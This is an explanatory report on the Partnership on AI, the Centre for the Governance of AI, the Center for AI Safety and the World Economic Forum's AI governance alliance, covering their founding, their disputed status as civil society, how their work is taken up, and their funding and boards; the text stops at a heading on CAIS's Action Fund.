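# Four organisations in AI governance: the Partnership on AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety and the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance

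## What are these four organisations, and are they civil society?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments write some of it, and companies, universities and nonprofits have written much of the rest or supplied the ideas behind it.

Four organisations outside government have been active in AI governance. The Partnership on AI (the Partnership) brings technology companies together with nonprofits and academics to write guidance on responsible practice. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute that began at the University of Oxford. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The AI Governance Alliance (the Alliance) is a programme of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss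 foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos. The Forum has since renamed the programme the AI Global Alliance.

### Why bodies outside government have a part

Governments were late to set standards for AI. The Partnership on AI was founded in 2016, according to its announcement about new members. The first intergovernmental standard on AI, a set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), came in 2019, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive statute on the technology, entered into force only in August 2024. In the meantime, companies that wanted rules had to write their own or adopt existing ones. Most of the existing ones were voluntary frameworks, which are published sets of practices that organisations have no legal duty to follow.

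Two months before hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government (2023) wrote that businesses, academia and civil society were "already taking forward critical work" on AI, alongside individual countries and international bodies.

The other reason is that many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that decision-makers often lack essential information even about what current systems can do, and that expertise inside government bodies is "normally uncomfortably scarce". His diagnosis is plausible, though he has an interest in it because GovAI exists to fill that gap.

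New laws have changed the demand for outside work but not ended it. An outside body that might once have proposed a practice because no rule existed can now help work out what a rule requires. GovAI's plans for 2026, for example, include research on how AI companies can comply with legal requirements from California, New York and the EU.

### What kind of organisation each one is

A civil society organisation acts on public questions and is neither part of government nor run for profit. A multistakeholder body brings companies, governments, academics and nonprofits together to deliberate. A research institute produces analysis and depends on others to use it. An advocacy group campaigns for a particular outcome, such as wider public concern or a new law. These categories overlap, since a single charity can do both research and advocacy.

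Of the four, GovAI is most clearly a research institute. It describes its central subject as the threat that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Its researchers study how developers should decide what to build and release, how governments can regulate them, how states might coordinate, and how access to computing power affects the outcome. GovAI also trains newcomers through three-month fellowships, which drew 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It presents its work as informing decisions, but some of its papers recommend policy. A 2025 report on British AI regulation proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for advanced AI development.

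The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *About us* lists research, field-building and advocacy as its three activities. Field-building means recruiting and equipping researchers, which CAIS does through courses, competitions and a computing cluster that about 20 research labs use. Under advocacy, CAIS includes raising public awareness of AI risks, giving technical expertise to government bodies and advising industry leaders.

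The Partnership on AI is a multistakeholder body with few governments in it. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes it as a "nonprofit global community of academic, civil society, and industry organizations". The report lists about 140 funders and partners, including Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and UNICEF. At least one state body, the Korea AI Safety Institute, has also joined.

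The Alliance fits the multistakeholder description more fully, because it draws members from government as well as from industry, academia and civil society. The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* page calls it a "global, multistakeholder community". The Forum's *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence* (2024) reported more than 350 members from over 280 organisations a year after the launch, and its *About the AI Global Alliance* now reports just over 600 from more than 500.

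| Organisation | Founded | Seat | Legal form | Size today | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | San Francisco | US 501(c)(3) charity | About 140 named funders and partners | Guidance and voluntary frameworks |
| GovAI | 2018; independent since 2021 | London | US 501(c)(3) charity with a UK subsidiary | About 60 team members | Research, policy advice and training |
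| CAIS | 2022 | San Francisco | US 501(c)(3) charity | Computing cluster for about 20 research labs | Safety research, public statements and advocacy |
| The Alliance | 2023 | Geneva | Programme of the World Economic Forum, a Swiss not-for-profit foundation | Just over 600 members from more than 500 organisations | Reports and playbooks |

The sizes in the table measure different things. GovAI's *Team* page listed about 60 people in November 2026, including visiting scholars, while it had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025. The figures for the Partnership and the Alliance count participants, most of whom work elsewhere. CAIS gives no headcount on its *About us* page, so the table shows the reach of its computing cluster. GovAI's founding date depends on what counts as its start. Its website gives 2018, while Garfinkel's "ten years ago" counts from 2016, when a predecessor group started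 at Yale.

A 501(c)(3) is a charity, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts it from income tax. Donors can usually deduct their gifts, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit for its stated purpose, but its donors generally get no deduction. A charity that wants to lobby heavily often works alongside a separate 501(c)(4). CAIS mentions a sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, in a job advertisement on Jobera.

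The World Economic Forum has a more unusual status. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015) confirmed its standing as a foundation and recorded that the Swiss government had recognised it as an "other international body", a category in Swiss law that brings practical benefits such as easier recruitment. The Forum's *Our Institutional Framework* describes this more grandly as the status of "an international organization for public-private cooperation", but the Forum is not an organisation of states like the United Nations.

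Several of these names are easy to misspell or confuse with others. GovAI uses the British spelling "Centre", even in the name of its American parent company, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., according to GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026). CAIS uses the American "Center" and pronounces its initials "case". It has no connection with CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is a US government body. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the Department of Commerce, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. By late 2026 NIST was also using the initials CAISSI on CAISI's page. The Partnership on AI is separate from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative with 46 member countries and the European Union.

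### The dispute over the label

GovAI and CAIS count as civil society under almost any definition. The Partnership's status is disputed because technology companies helped to found it, and the Alliance's because it belongs to a body that corporate members fund.

*We the peoples*, a 2004 report by a United Nations panel chaired by former Brazilian president Fernando Henrique Cardoso, gives a strict definition of civil society. It covers the voluntary associations that citizens form, outside their families, friends and businesses, to advance their interests, ideas and ideologies. These include trade unions, social movements, universities and public-benefit nonprofits. The report places firms in the private sector, along with business federations, employer associations and industry lobby groups. The UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC) still gives this definition in its library guide,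 *Civil society*.

The Partnership does not easily qualify on that reading. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its original support came from multi-year grants by Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and its bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. A body half governed by companies is hard to describe as an association of citizens outside their businesses. The Alliance fits the definition even less well because it is a programme of the Forum. But both include nonprofits and academics, so neither is simply a business federation. The UN panel had a separate term for such arrangements, "multi-stakeholder partnerships", and recommended that the UN invest more in them. Someone who holds to the strict definition can therefore welcome the Partnership's work without calling it civil society.

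The OECD definition, from a 2021 recommendation on aid and development, is slightly different. It separates civil society from for-profit enterprises, but an organisation's founders don't affect whether it qualifies. The organisation itself must be not-for-profit, non-state, non-partisan, non-violent and self-governing. The Partnership is not-for-profit and claims to be self-governing, saying that its partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Whether that holds in practice depends on how its board and funding work. The Alliance does not qualify, whether or not the Forum does, because it is a programme within the Forum and so does not govern itself.

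Jan Aart Scholte, a political scientist then at the University of Warwick, defended the broad view in *Civil Society and Democracy in Global Governance* (2001). He treated civil society as a political space in which voluntary associations deliberately try to shape the rules of social life. This definition includes business forums, think tanks, foundations and labour unions, as well as groups that want to keep the existing rules. Scholte's opening example of activity that people call civil society is the World Economic Forum, which had some 900 global companies as members when it promoted a new round of world trade talks in the mid-1980s. All four organisations seem to fit this definition, the Alliance as an arm of the Forum.

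Scholte's definition is broad, but he wrote that civil society activity, strictly, pursues neither public office nor financial gain. He accepted that industry lobbies often straddle the line between civil society and the market, and he warned that companies may sponsor nonprofits as front organisations. His definition alone therefore does not settle whether a company-backed body is part of civil society. It includes such a body on the assumption that the body does something other than serve its backers' commercial interests, and critics doubt that assumption.

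Official use of the term "civil society" is loose. The attendance list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) placed the Partnership, GovAI and CAIS under "Academia and civil society". The same heading covered the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, appeared among the companies. The World Economic Forum was not on the list. Such a broad heading is weak evidence of what the Partnership is, but it does show that a government was willing to group it with civil society.

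The label matters because a government or international body that invites civil society usually wants someone to speak for people whom neither the state nor industry represents. If a body with company directors takes one of those places, companies may gain a second voice. The case for the broad view is that the boundaries are "porous", as the UN panel conceded, and that a forum without companies would have less access to the people who build AI systems. Independence from companies does not make an organisation representative either, since nobody elected GovAI or CAIS. The most accurate and least contentious description is probably that GovAI and CAIS are civil society organisations, and the Partnership and the Alliance are multistakeholder bodies in which civil society takes part.

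### Levels of uptake

An organisation of either kind may publish much that nobody uses. Uptake means that a government or company uses its output. It ranges from a passing mention to a rule backed by penalties.

*Citation* is at the weak end, as when a ministry's consultation paper lists a GovAI report among its references. The ministry may have relied on the report or only known that it existed. *Endorsement* is stronger, because someone puts their name to the text. By CAIS's count, 600 leading AI researchers and public figures signed its statement on AI risk, though signing didn't commit them to any particular action.

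*Reported adoption* means that a company or government says it has put the work into practice. For example, several organisations that support the Partnership's framework on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered) have written their own case studies of how they apply it. *Verified adoption* means that someone independent has checked that the work is in use. GovAI researchers have studied how outside reviewers could test whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks, the written policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Such a review would count as verification if it found a company following a practice that GovAI had recommended.

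A *legal duty* is the strongest form, because ignoring it breaks the law. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU Code of Practice, which Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped draft as a vice-chair, sets out how developers can meet their duties. It is a weaker form, because companies choose whether to sign it and may show compliance in other ways.

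The *movement of people* does not fit on this scale, since a person can bring ideas to a new job without leaving a document that shows it. Jade Leung helped to found and lead GovAI, later worked for OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. A career like this puts someone with GovAI's training close to decisions, but it is hard to tell how much difference GovAI made, because Leung might have reached the same post and given the same advice by another route.

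## How and why were they founded?

The Partnership and GovAI trace their origins to 2016, when AI had begun to work well in consumer products. CAIS followed in 2022, before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started a boom, and the Alliance followed in 2023, after the boom had begun.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society on 28 September 2016. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, took Google's seat on the board. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, served as interim co-chairs.

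The Partnership on AI was planned as a nonprofit that would "advance public understanding" of AI, carry out research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability, according to *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), published in *Fortune* on the day of the announcement. It did not intend to lobby governments.

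The founders spoke mostly about trust. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, said the partnership would help "improve customer trust and benefit society". Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said industry researchers took the public's trust in them very seriously. Suleyman and Google's Greg Corrado said, more practically, that the partnership would make it easier for AI teams at different companies to share what they had learned.

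Parloff was more sceptical. He noted that the five companies were competing to sell AI products, and wrote that the partnership seemed to be aimed at least partly at "dispelling and defusing public concerns". He considered some of those concerns rational, such as the fear of losing jobs, but called others irrational, "or at least premature", including the idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human control. The Partnership now displays the *New York Times* headline, "Protecting Humans and Jobs from Robots Is 5 Tech Giants' Goal", on its anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*.

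Parloff's account and the founders' can both be true. A company that needs its customers' trust has reason both to behave well and to calm people down, and either reason would lead it to pay for a body that writes best practices.

The founders planned from the start to share control. Each of the five companies would have one seat on a ten-member board, and academics and nonprofits would fill the other five. When Apple joined in January 2017, the companies' seats rose to six, and six nonprofit directors joined the board the same year. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats their arrival as the point when it became a multistakeholder organisation, so for its first few months it was a group of technology companies.

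Accounts of the founding differ because Apple joined late. The Partnership's timeline lists five founding companies, while its FAQ lists six, including Apple. Apple received founding-member status although it was not part of the September announcement.

The Partnership on AI's membership widened quickly. In May 2017 the research institute Data & Society announced that it was joining, along with companies such as eBay, Intel and SAP and nonprofits such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The American Civil Liberties Union and OpenAI were already partners. Some of the nonprofits later left.

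The partners held their first full meeting in Berlin in 2017, and working groups began the following year on four subjects: fairness, transparency and accountability; safety-critical AI; labour and the economy; and AI's wider influence on society. Safety was thus an early topic, but "safety-critical" usually refers to systems whose failure could injure someone, such as self-driving cars, and does not imply a concern with human extinction.

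Rebecca Finlay, a board member who had been acting executive director, became chief executive in 2021. The biggest change since then has been in the Partnership's dealings with governments. The Partnership dates its entry into "the policy sphere" to 2023, when it held a policy forum in New York, formed a policy steering committee and took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It added a European steering committee in 2025. The Partnership still says that it does not lobby, and distinguishes lobbying from being a resource for policymakers. The distinction is defensible, but it allows much more contact with governments than the 2016 announcement suggested.

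In its tenth year, the Partnership adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 that centres on trust in the AI value chain, the sequence of organisations that build, supply and use AI systems. It now argues that commitments are not enough without "evidence that they're being kept". It also promised an annual report on whether efforts at responsible AI are producing results.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

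GovAI's founders thought that AI would probably transform the world within a few decades, as Ben Garfinkel recalled in GovAI's annual report for 2025. He called that premise speculative for its time. DeepMind's systems could beat the best human players at Go and at some Atari games, but he described the most impressive AI of the day as "more or less toys". Garfinkel was writing a decade later, when events had made the premise look far-sighted, so his account is not neutral, but GovAI's early research does support it.

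Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied the causes of war, founded GovAI. He started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, the year from which Garfinkel counts. The work then moved to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied risks to humanity's long-term survival, where it became the Governance of AI Program and later the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2018 date on GovAI's website refers to this Oxford programme.

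Dafoe set out the programme's purpose in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, published in August 2018. The agenda asks how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI, and divides the question into three areas of research:

- The *technical landscape* covers what AI systems may become able to do, how soon, and what inputs such as data and computing power they will need.
- *AI politics* covers the interests of companies, governments, researchers and the public, and how they might compete or cooperate.
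- *Ideal governance* covers the institutions that people would want if they could design them freely.

The dangers Dafoe listed were largely political and economic, including mass unemployment, stronger authoritarian governments, instability between nuclear powers, and a race in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. The danger of a race helps to explain why a political scientist would take up the subject, because even if engineers know how to make a system safe, a company or country that fears losing may not take the time to do it.

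The Future of Humanity Institute, which later housed GovAI, also joined the Partnership in May 2017. It was therefore working in the same forum as the technology companies before GovAI had its present name.

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 and became a nonprofit project. Dafoe joined DeepMind that year, and Garfinkel took over as leader. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020, which would have made it hard for any group inside the institute to grow. The institute closed in April 2024.

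Leaving the university did not make GovAI fully independent. Its legal home for the next few years was Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. GovAI describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization", so the final separation must have come during 2024. It completed its first audit in 2025, covering its 2024 accounts. Four dates are therefore in use, and each is correct for a different event:

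| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Dafoe's research group started at Yale |
| 2018 | The programme took shape at Oxford |
| 2021 | GovAI left the university |
| 2024 | GovAI became a separate legal organisation |

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It said it moved mainly to make it easier to hold events, host visitors and meet officials. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, spoke at an event there that November.

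GovAI opened its first American fellowship in Washington in October 2025. It planned a larger one for summer 2026, followed by a part-time policy course for congressional and executive branch staff. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and two of the new visiting researchers worked specifically on informing US policy. These moves fit GovAI's stated aim of helping decision-makers. They also took it some way from the university setting where Dafoe wrote the agenda, and from the pace of academic work.

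### The Center for AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Hendrycks had just finished a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was known for designing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

They mainly wanted to address a shortage of research and researchers. A year earlier, Hendrycks and three colleagues had published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which argued that the field needed to treat safety as a set of technical problems that ordinary machine learning researchers could work on. The paper named four. *Robustness* is keeping a system working under unusual or hostile conditions, *monitoring* is detecting when something is going wrong inside it, and *alignment* is making it pursue the goals its designers intend. *Systemic safety* concerns the setting in which people use the system, such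 as the computer security around it.

Dafoe's approach at GovAI began with the question of how governments and companies would behave, while CAIS began with the AI systems themselves. But both organisations believed that AI could become far more powerful than it was, and that work on the dangers should start before that happened.

One of CAIS's first programmes, ML Safety Scholars, paid undergraduates to spend nine weeks in the summer of 2022 studying machine learning and its safety problems. CAIS later added the computing cluster because academics who wanted to study large models often could not afford the hardware. Its public advocacy became prominent only in 2023, when the statement on AI risk made the organisation widely known.

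Advocacy also led to CAIS's sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, which can lobby freely as a 501(c)(4). The two are legally separate but have related aims, and people often confuse them. For example, journalists may write that "CAIS" supports a bill when it was the Action Fund that promoted it.

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appointed Devin Kim as its first president, according to its *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Kim had been an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he led work on tools for refining models after their initial training. He took charge of research and strategy, while Hendrycks remained executive director. The same day, CAIS announced the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organisation for national security work.

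CAIS began by trying to interest machine learning students in safety. Four years later, in a sign of how it has changed, it hired Kim, a senior engineer from a leading AI developer, as president. Hendrycks praised Kim's ability to explain the technology to people "outside the technical community".

### The AI Governance Alliance

The World Economic Forum had set up two AI bodies before the Alliance. The first was the Global Artificial Intelligence Council, one of six councils on emerging technologies that first met in San Francisco in May 2019. Its co-chairs were Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. The councils were to deal with "governance gaps", which the World Economic Forum (2019) defined as the absence of well-defined rules for a new technology.

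Richard Samans, a managing director of the Forum, complained that companies and governments were "not moving fast enough to anticipate social expectations". He also claimed that the councils were the first place where leaders from different sectors and regions would discuss the governance of such technologies continuously and at a high level. By then the Partnership had been holding discussions on AI for more than two years, although with little government participation.

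According to the World Economic Forum (2021), more than 175 organisations had proposed ethical principles for AI by January 2021, and the result was fragmentation. Companies had plenty of principles to choose from but few tools for applying them. In response, the Forum set up the Global AI Action Alliance (GAIA), with more than 100 companies, governments, nonprofits and universities as members. Its plans included a certification mark for responsible AI systems. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, co-chaired its steering committee with Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that works on AI and data.

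GAIA also had a commercial purpose. The Forum began its announcement by saying that AI could add $14 trillion to the world economy by 2035, and warned that this depended on responsible use. It cited recent controversies over facial recognition and COVID-19 tracking as evidence that public trust was not guaranteed.

The Forum then started again in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. From 26 to 28 April 2023 it held a summit on the subject in San Francisco (World Economic Forum, *Breaking Down Barriers*, 2023). Discussions among the more than 100 participants led to 30 recommendations on responsible development, open innovation and social progress, which the Forum published as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI*.

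The World Economic Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance on 15 June 2023. It acknowledged that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and individual countries were already working on rules and principles, but argued that these efforts alone were "not enough" for a technology that was spreading so quickly (World Economic Forum, 2023). It believed that cooperation between governments and companies across the world was missing. This argument is reasonable, and the Forum could be expected to make it, because such cooperation is its main business.

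The Alliance began work in three areas: safe systems, the use of AI in industry, and regulation. In its launch announcement, the World Economic Forum invited businesses, academics and regulators to contribute, but the supporters it quoted were all company executives, from Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. These were four of the five companies that had announced the Partnership on AI seven years earlier, when Meta was called Facebook. In his statement, Nick Clegg of Meta called for open development of AI, which suited Meta because it was sharing its models with outside researchers. The list of supporters shows whose backing the Forum most wanted to display, but not who controlled the Alliance.

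More than 200 leaders attended a second San Francisco summit in November 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) reports their call for an international framework on AI. The Alliance published its first three papers in January 2024, one for each area of work.

Membership grew from about 350 in mid-2024 to just over 600. The Forum does not date the later count. It is probably from about autumn 2025, because VdA (2025), a Portuguese law firm with a partner who contributed to an Alliance playbook, was then describing a group of more than 600 experts. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* gives more than 1,200 individual members from over 600 organisations. The higher figure could reflect recent growth or a broader definition of membership. The number of members is weak evidence of how many people do any of the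 work.

The Forum renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance between autumn 2025 and the end of summer 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Research reveals 9 essential plays to govern AI responsibly* (2025), published in September, still used the old name, as did VdA on 6 October. The new name appears in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published on 1 September. The initials AIGA fit both names, so they can't be used to date a document. The Alliance's own timeline doesn't record the change, and calls the June 2023 launch the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance".

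That timeline doesn't explain why the Alliance dropped the word "governance" either. The most likely reason is that the old name no longer described most of the Alliance's work, which had already widened. In 2024 the Alliance belonged to the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. It now belongs to the Centre for AI Excellence, and regulation is one of seven areas of work. Others cover energy, national competitiveness and companies that organise themselves around AI, and one programme recognises businesses for successful uses of the technology. The Forum's annual report lists competitiveness first in the steering committee's remit, followed by governance and real-world impact.

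In 2021, the Forum said it had created GAIA to "accelerate the adoption" of trusted AI. In 2023, when generative AI was new and alarming, it put "governance" in the new alliance's name. It has since returned to emphasising adoption.

### What the founding dates show

The Partnership and GovAI started in the same year, after the same technical progress, but their founders had different concerns. The companies that founded the Partnership already used speech recognition, translation and image recognition in their products, so a loss of public trust would have affected them immediately. Dafoe, who founded GovAI, had no products to sell and was concerned with systems that did not yet exist.

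CAIS's founders were already training students in the summer before ChatGPT was released. CAIS is sometimes associated with the alarm that followed the release, because its statement on AI risk appeared six months after the chatbot. ChatGPT gave CAIS a much larger audience for a worry that Hendrycks had been writing about since at least 2021. Parloff had called a similar worry premature in 2016.

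The Alliance is the only one of the four whose founding ChatGPT probably prompted. The April summit and the launch announcement were both about generative AI, and the Forum said it was acting because the technology was developing so quickly. But this explains only why the Forum created a new body in 2023. Since at least the councils of 2019, it had been concerned that mistrust and a lack of rules would hold back a valuable technology. That concern was much closer to what Amazon and Facebook had said about the Partnership than to the fears behind GovAI or CAIS.

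## Who pays for them, and who controls them?

An organisation's budget limits how much it can do, and its mix of donors affects how freely it can act. A nonprofit with one large donor may have to shrink if that donor leaves, a risk that is smaller with forty small donors. Whoever funds a US charity, its board of directors has formal control and can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

The Partnership, GovAI and CAIS are all US charities, so they must file a Form 990, an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that anyone can read. The form covers income, spending, assets, directors and the pay of senior staff. Charities also report their largest donors to the IRS, but they may remove the names from the public copy. The Alliance is part of a Swiss foundation, so it does not file a Form 990.

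### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI took in $9.0 million in 2024 and spent $8.4 million, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). It employed 28 people during the year and paid Rebecca Finlay, its chief executive, $337,293. Contributions made up 93% of its income, and most of the rest was $523,230 in rental income. The Partnership owned no buildings and paid one landlord $637,513 that year for office rent and services, so it was presumably subletting part of the space.

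Earlier years look less comfortable. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in the news organisation's database of nonprofit tax filings, gives these figures:

| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
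| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership raised $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million. The founding companies' multi-year grants probably explain the gap, because US accounting rules generally require a charity to record a firm pledge in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash comes later. The Partnership then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, using up $7.3 million. By the end of 2023 its net assets would have covered about ten months of spending. It returned to surplus in 2024.

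Companies provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%, according to its annual report, which gives no dollar total. The same share of 2024 contributions, 53%, would have been about $4.4 million. The MacArthur Foundation gave the Partnership a three-year grant of $750,000 in 2022. Granted AI, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings, lists $250,000 from MacArthur in 2024, the same amount from the Annie E. Casey Foundation and $125,000 from the Ford Foundation.

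The tax return also contains a rough measure of how much the Partnership relies on large donors. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity of its type normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. Towards that third, the IRS counts gifts from any one company, private foundation or individual only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years.

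The Partnership's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, which puts the line at about $701,000. The portions of donors' giving above that line came to $15.0 million, or 45% of the $33.3 million in contributions. The large donors' true share was higher, because this figure leaves out the first $701,000 from each. The form doesn't require the number of large donors, but if there were six, they would have given about $19.2 million, or 58% of all contributions. The Partnership still passed the test easily, with 52% public support, and the near-even split between companies and philanthropy makes it unlikely that one donor pays for most of its work.

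Several formal rules are meant to keep these donors from controlling the results. Under one, the Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general support for the organisation, and classifies it legally as a charitable gift, not payment for a service. A company therefore can't pay for a report on a subject it likes, or withdraw its money from a single project it dislikes. But corporate partners contribute annually, so a company can still give less the following year. Foundations may attach purposes to their money. Ford's 2024 grant, for example, was for work on giving workers a voice in how AI develops.

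The bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, so neither group can outvote the other when every seat is filled and everyone attends. The 2024 return gives a total of 19 voting directors but lists only 18 people from outside the staff. The nineteenth is probably Finlay, whose vote could then break a tie. The return classes 17 of the 19 as independent, but the IRS test for independence mainly concerns whether the charity pays a director or does business with them, so an employee of a major donor can pass it.

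The Partnership's directors approve its overall research plan and strategy, but leave the substance of each project, including its conclusions, to others. This should stop a company's director from striking out an unwelcome finding, but the board can still steer the Partnership away from a whole subject, since choosing subjects is part of strategy. The board must also approve every new partner.

The founding companies have kept their seats on the Partnership on AI's board. The organisation's *Our Team*, in a version from before the latest changes, lists directors from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Intel and the bank Capital One. Google and DeepMind take turns in one seat. Other directors came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the University of Pretoria and the Ford Foundation, so companies are not the only funders with seats.

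Until recently the chair also came from one of the original corporate backers. Every return from 2017 to 2023 lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed him. When Holland's term ended, the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC. It had added three directors in August 2025, including Christina Colclough, as other directors' terms ended. That October it launched the SAIGE Council, an expert advisory body described in its *Announcements* as supporting its "excellence and independence". A chair from a public broadcaster is a real change, though a chair has only one vote. The council's role is to advise, so it has no obvious means of overruling anyone.

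### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI is now the larger organisation by spending. Its expenses were $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before. According to its annual report, about 60% went on people, including the seasonal fellows, and 20% on offices and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out its new London premises. The remaining 20% went on legal and financial services, events, travel and other running costs.

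The money comes almost entirely from philanthropy. GovAI names three main sources for 2025:

- Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a main funder of AI safety work.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give.

Smaller donors also gave through the websites Giving What We Can and Every.org. GovAI lists no AI company among its 2025 funders, which is the clearest difference between its finances and the Partnership's.

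GovAI depends heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI begins with $450,000 in 2020 and includes $3 million in 2023. By February 2025, the list had ten entries totalling $13.0 million. Most of the large awards were for general support, which GovAI could spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy recommends such grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, makes them.

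Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI $2,995,207 for general support in February 2025. Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* records another $441,613 from Open Philanthropy that month, and *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, also from Good Ventures, records a further $2,800,000 in June. The three awards total $6,236,820, equal to 52% of GovAI's spending that year, which gives some idea of its dependence on Open Philanthropy.

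Good Ventures also refers to support in May 2025. If that award was $1,000,000, the year's total comes to $7,236,820:

$7,236,820 ÷ $11,900,000 ≈ 61%

This percentage compares awards with spending, but an award announced in one year may be meant to last into the next or longer. If every 2025 award had to last two years, only $3.6 million would count towards 2025, or 30% of spending. But half of the $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2024 would then count towards 2025 as well, raising the share to 45%. GovAI may also have raised more than it spent, which would make the donor's share of its income lower than the donor's share of its spending.

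The exact figure therefore depends on how long each grant was meant to last, but about half is a reasonable estimate. GovAI could probably survive losing its largest donor, but not at its present size. That matters more after doubling its spending in a year, because salaries and rent are hard to cut quickly.

Coefficient Giving has no seat of its own on GovAI's board, which has five directors:

- Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University.
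- Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on AI at the University of Cambridge.
- Toby Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.
- Helen Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

McCauley and Toner were directors of OpenAI until November 2023. GovAI's board is much more like a university committee than the Partnership's is, and nobody on it represents a company that develops AI models. Its members also come from a fairly small field. Ord, for instance, wrote a 2025 paper on AI governance that GovAI lists among its publications, so at least one director contributes to the research the board oversees.

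GovAI's British subsidiary has a separate board, made up of Ord and two employees, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding, who could outvote him. This is common for a subsidiary and probably matters little, because the American parent has the final say and none of its five directors is on GovAI's senior staff.

### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

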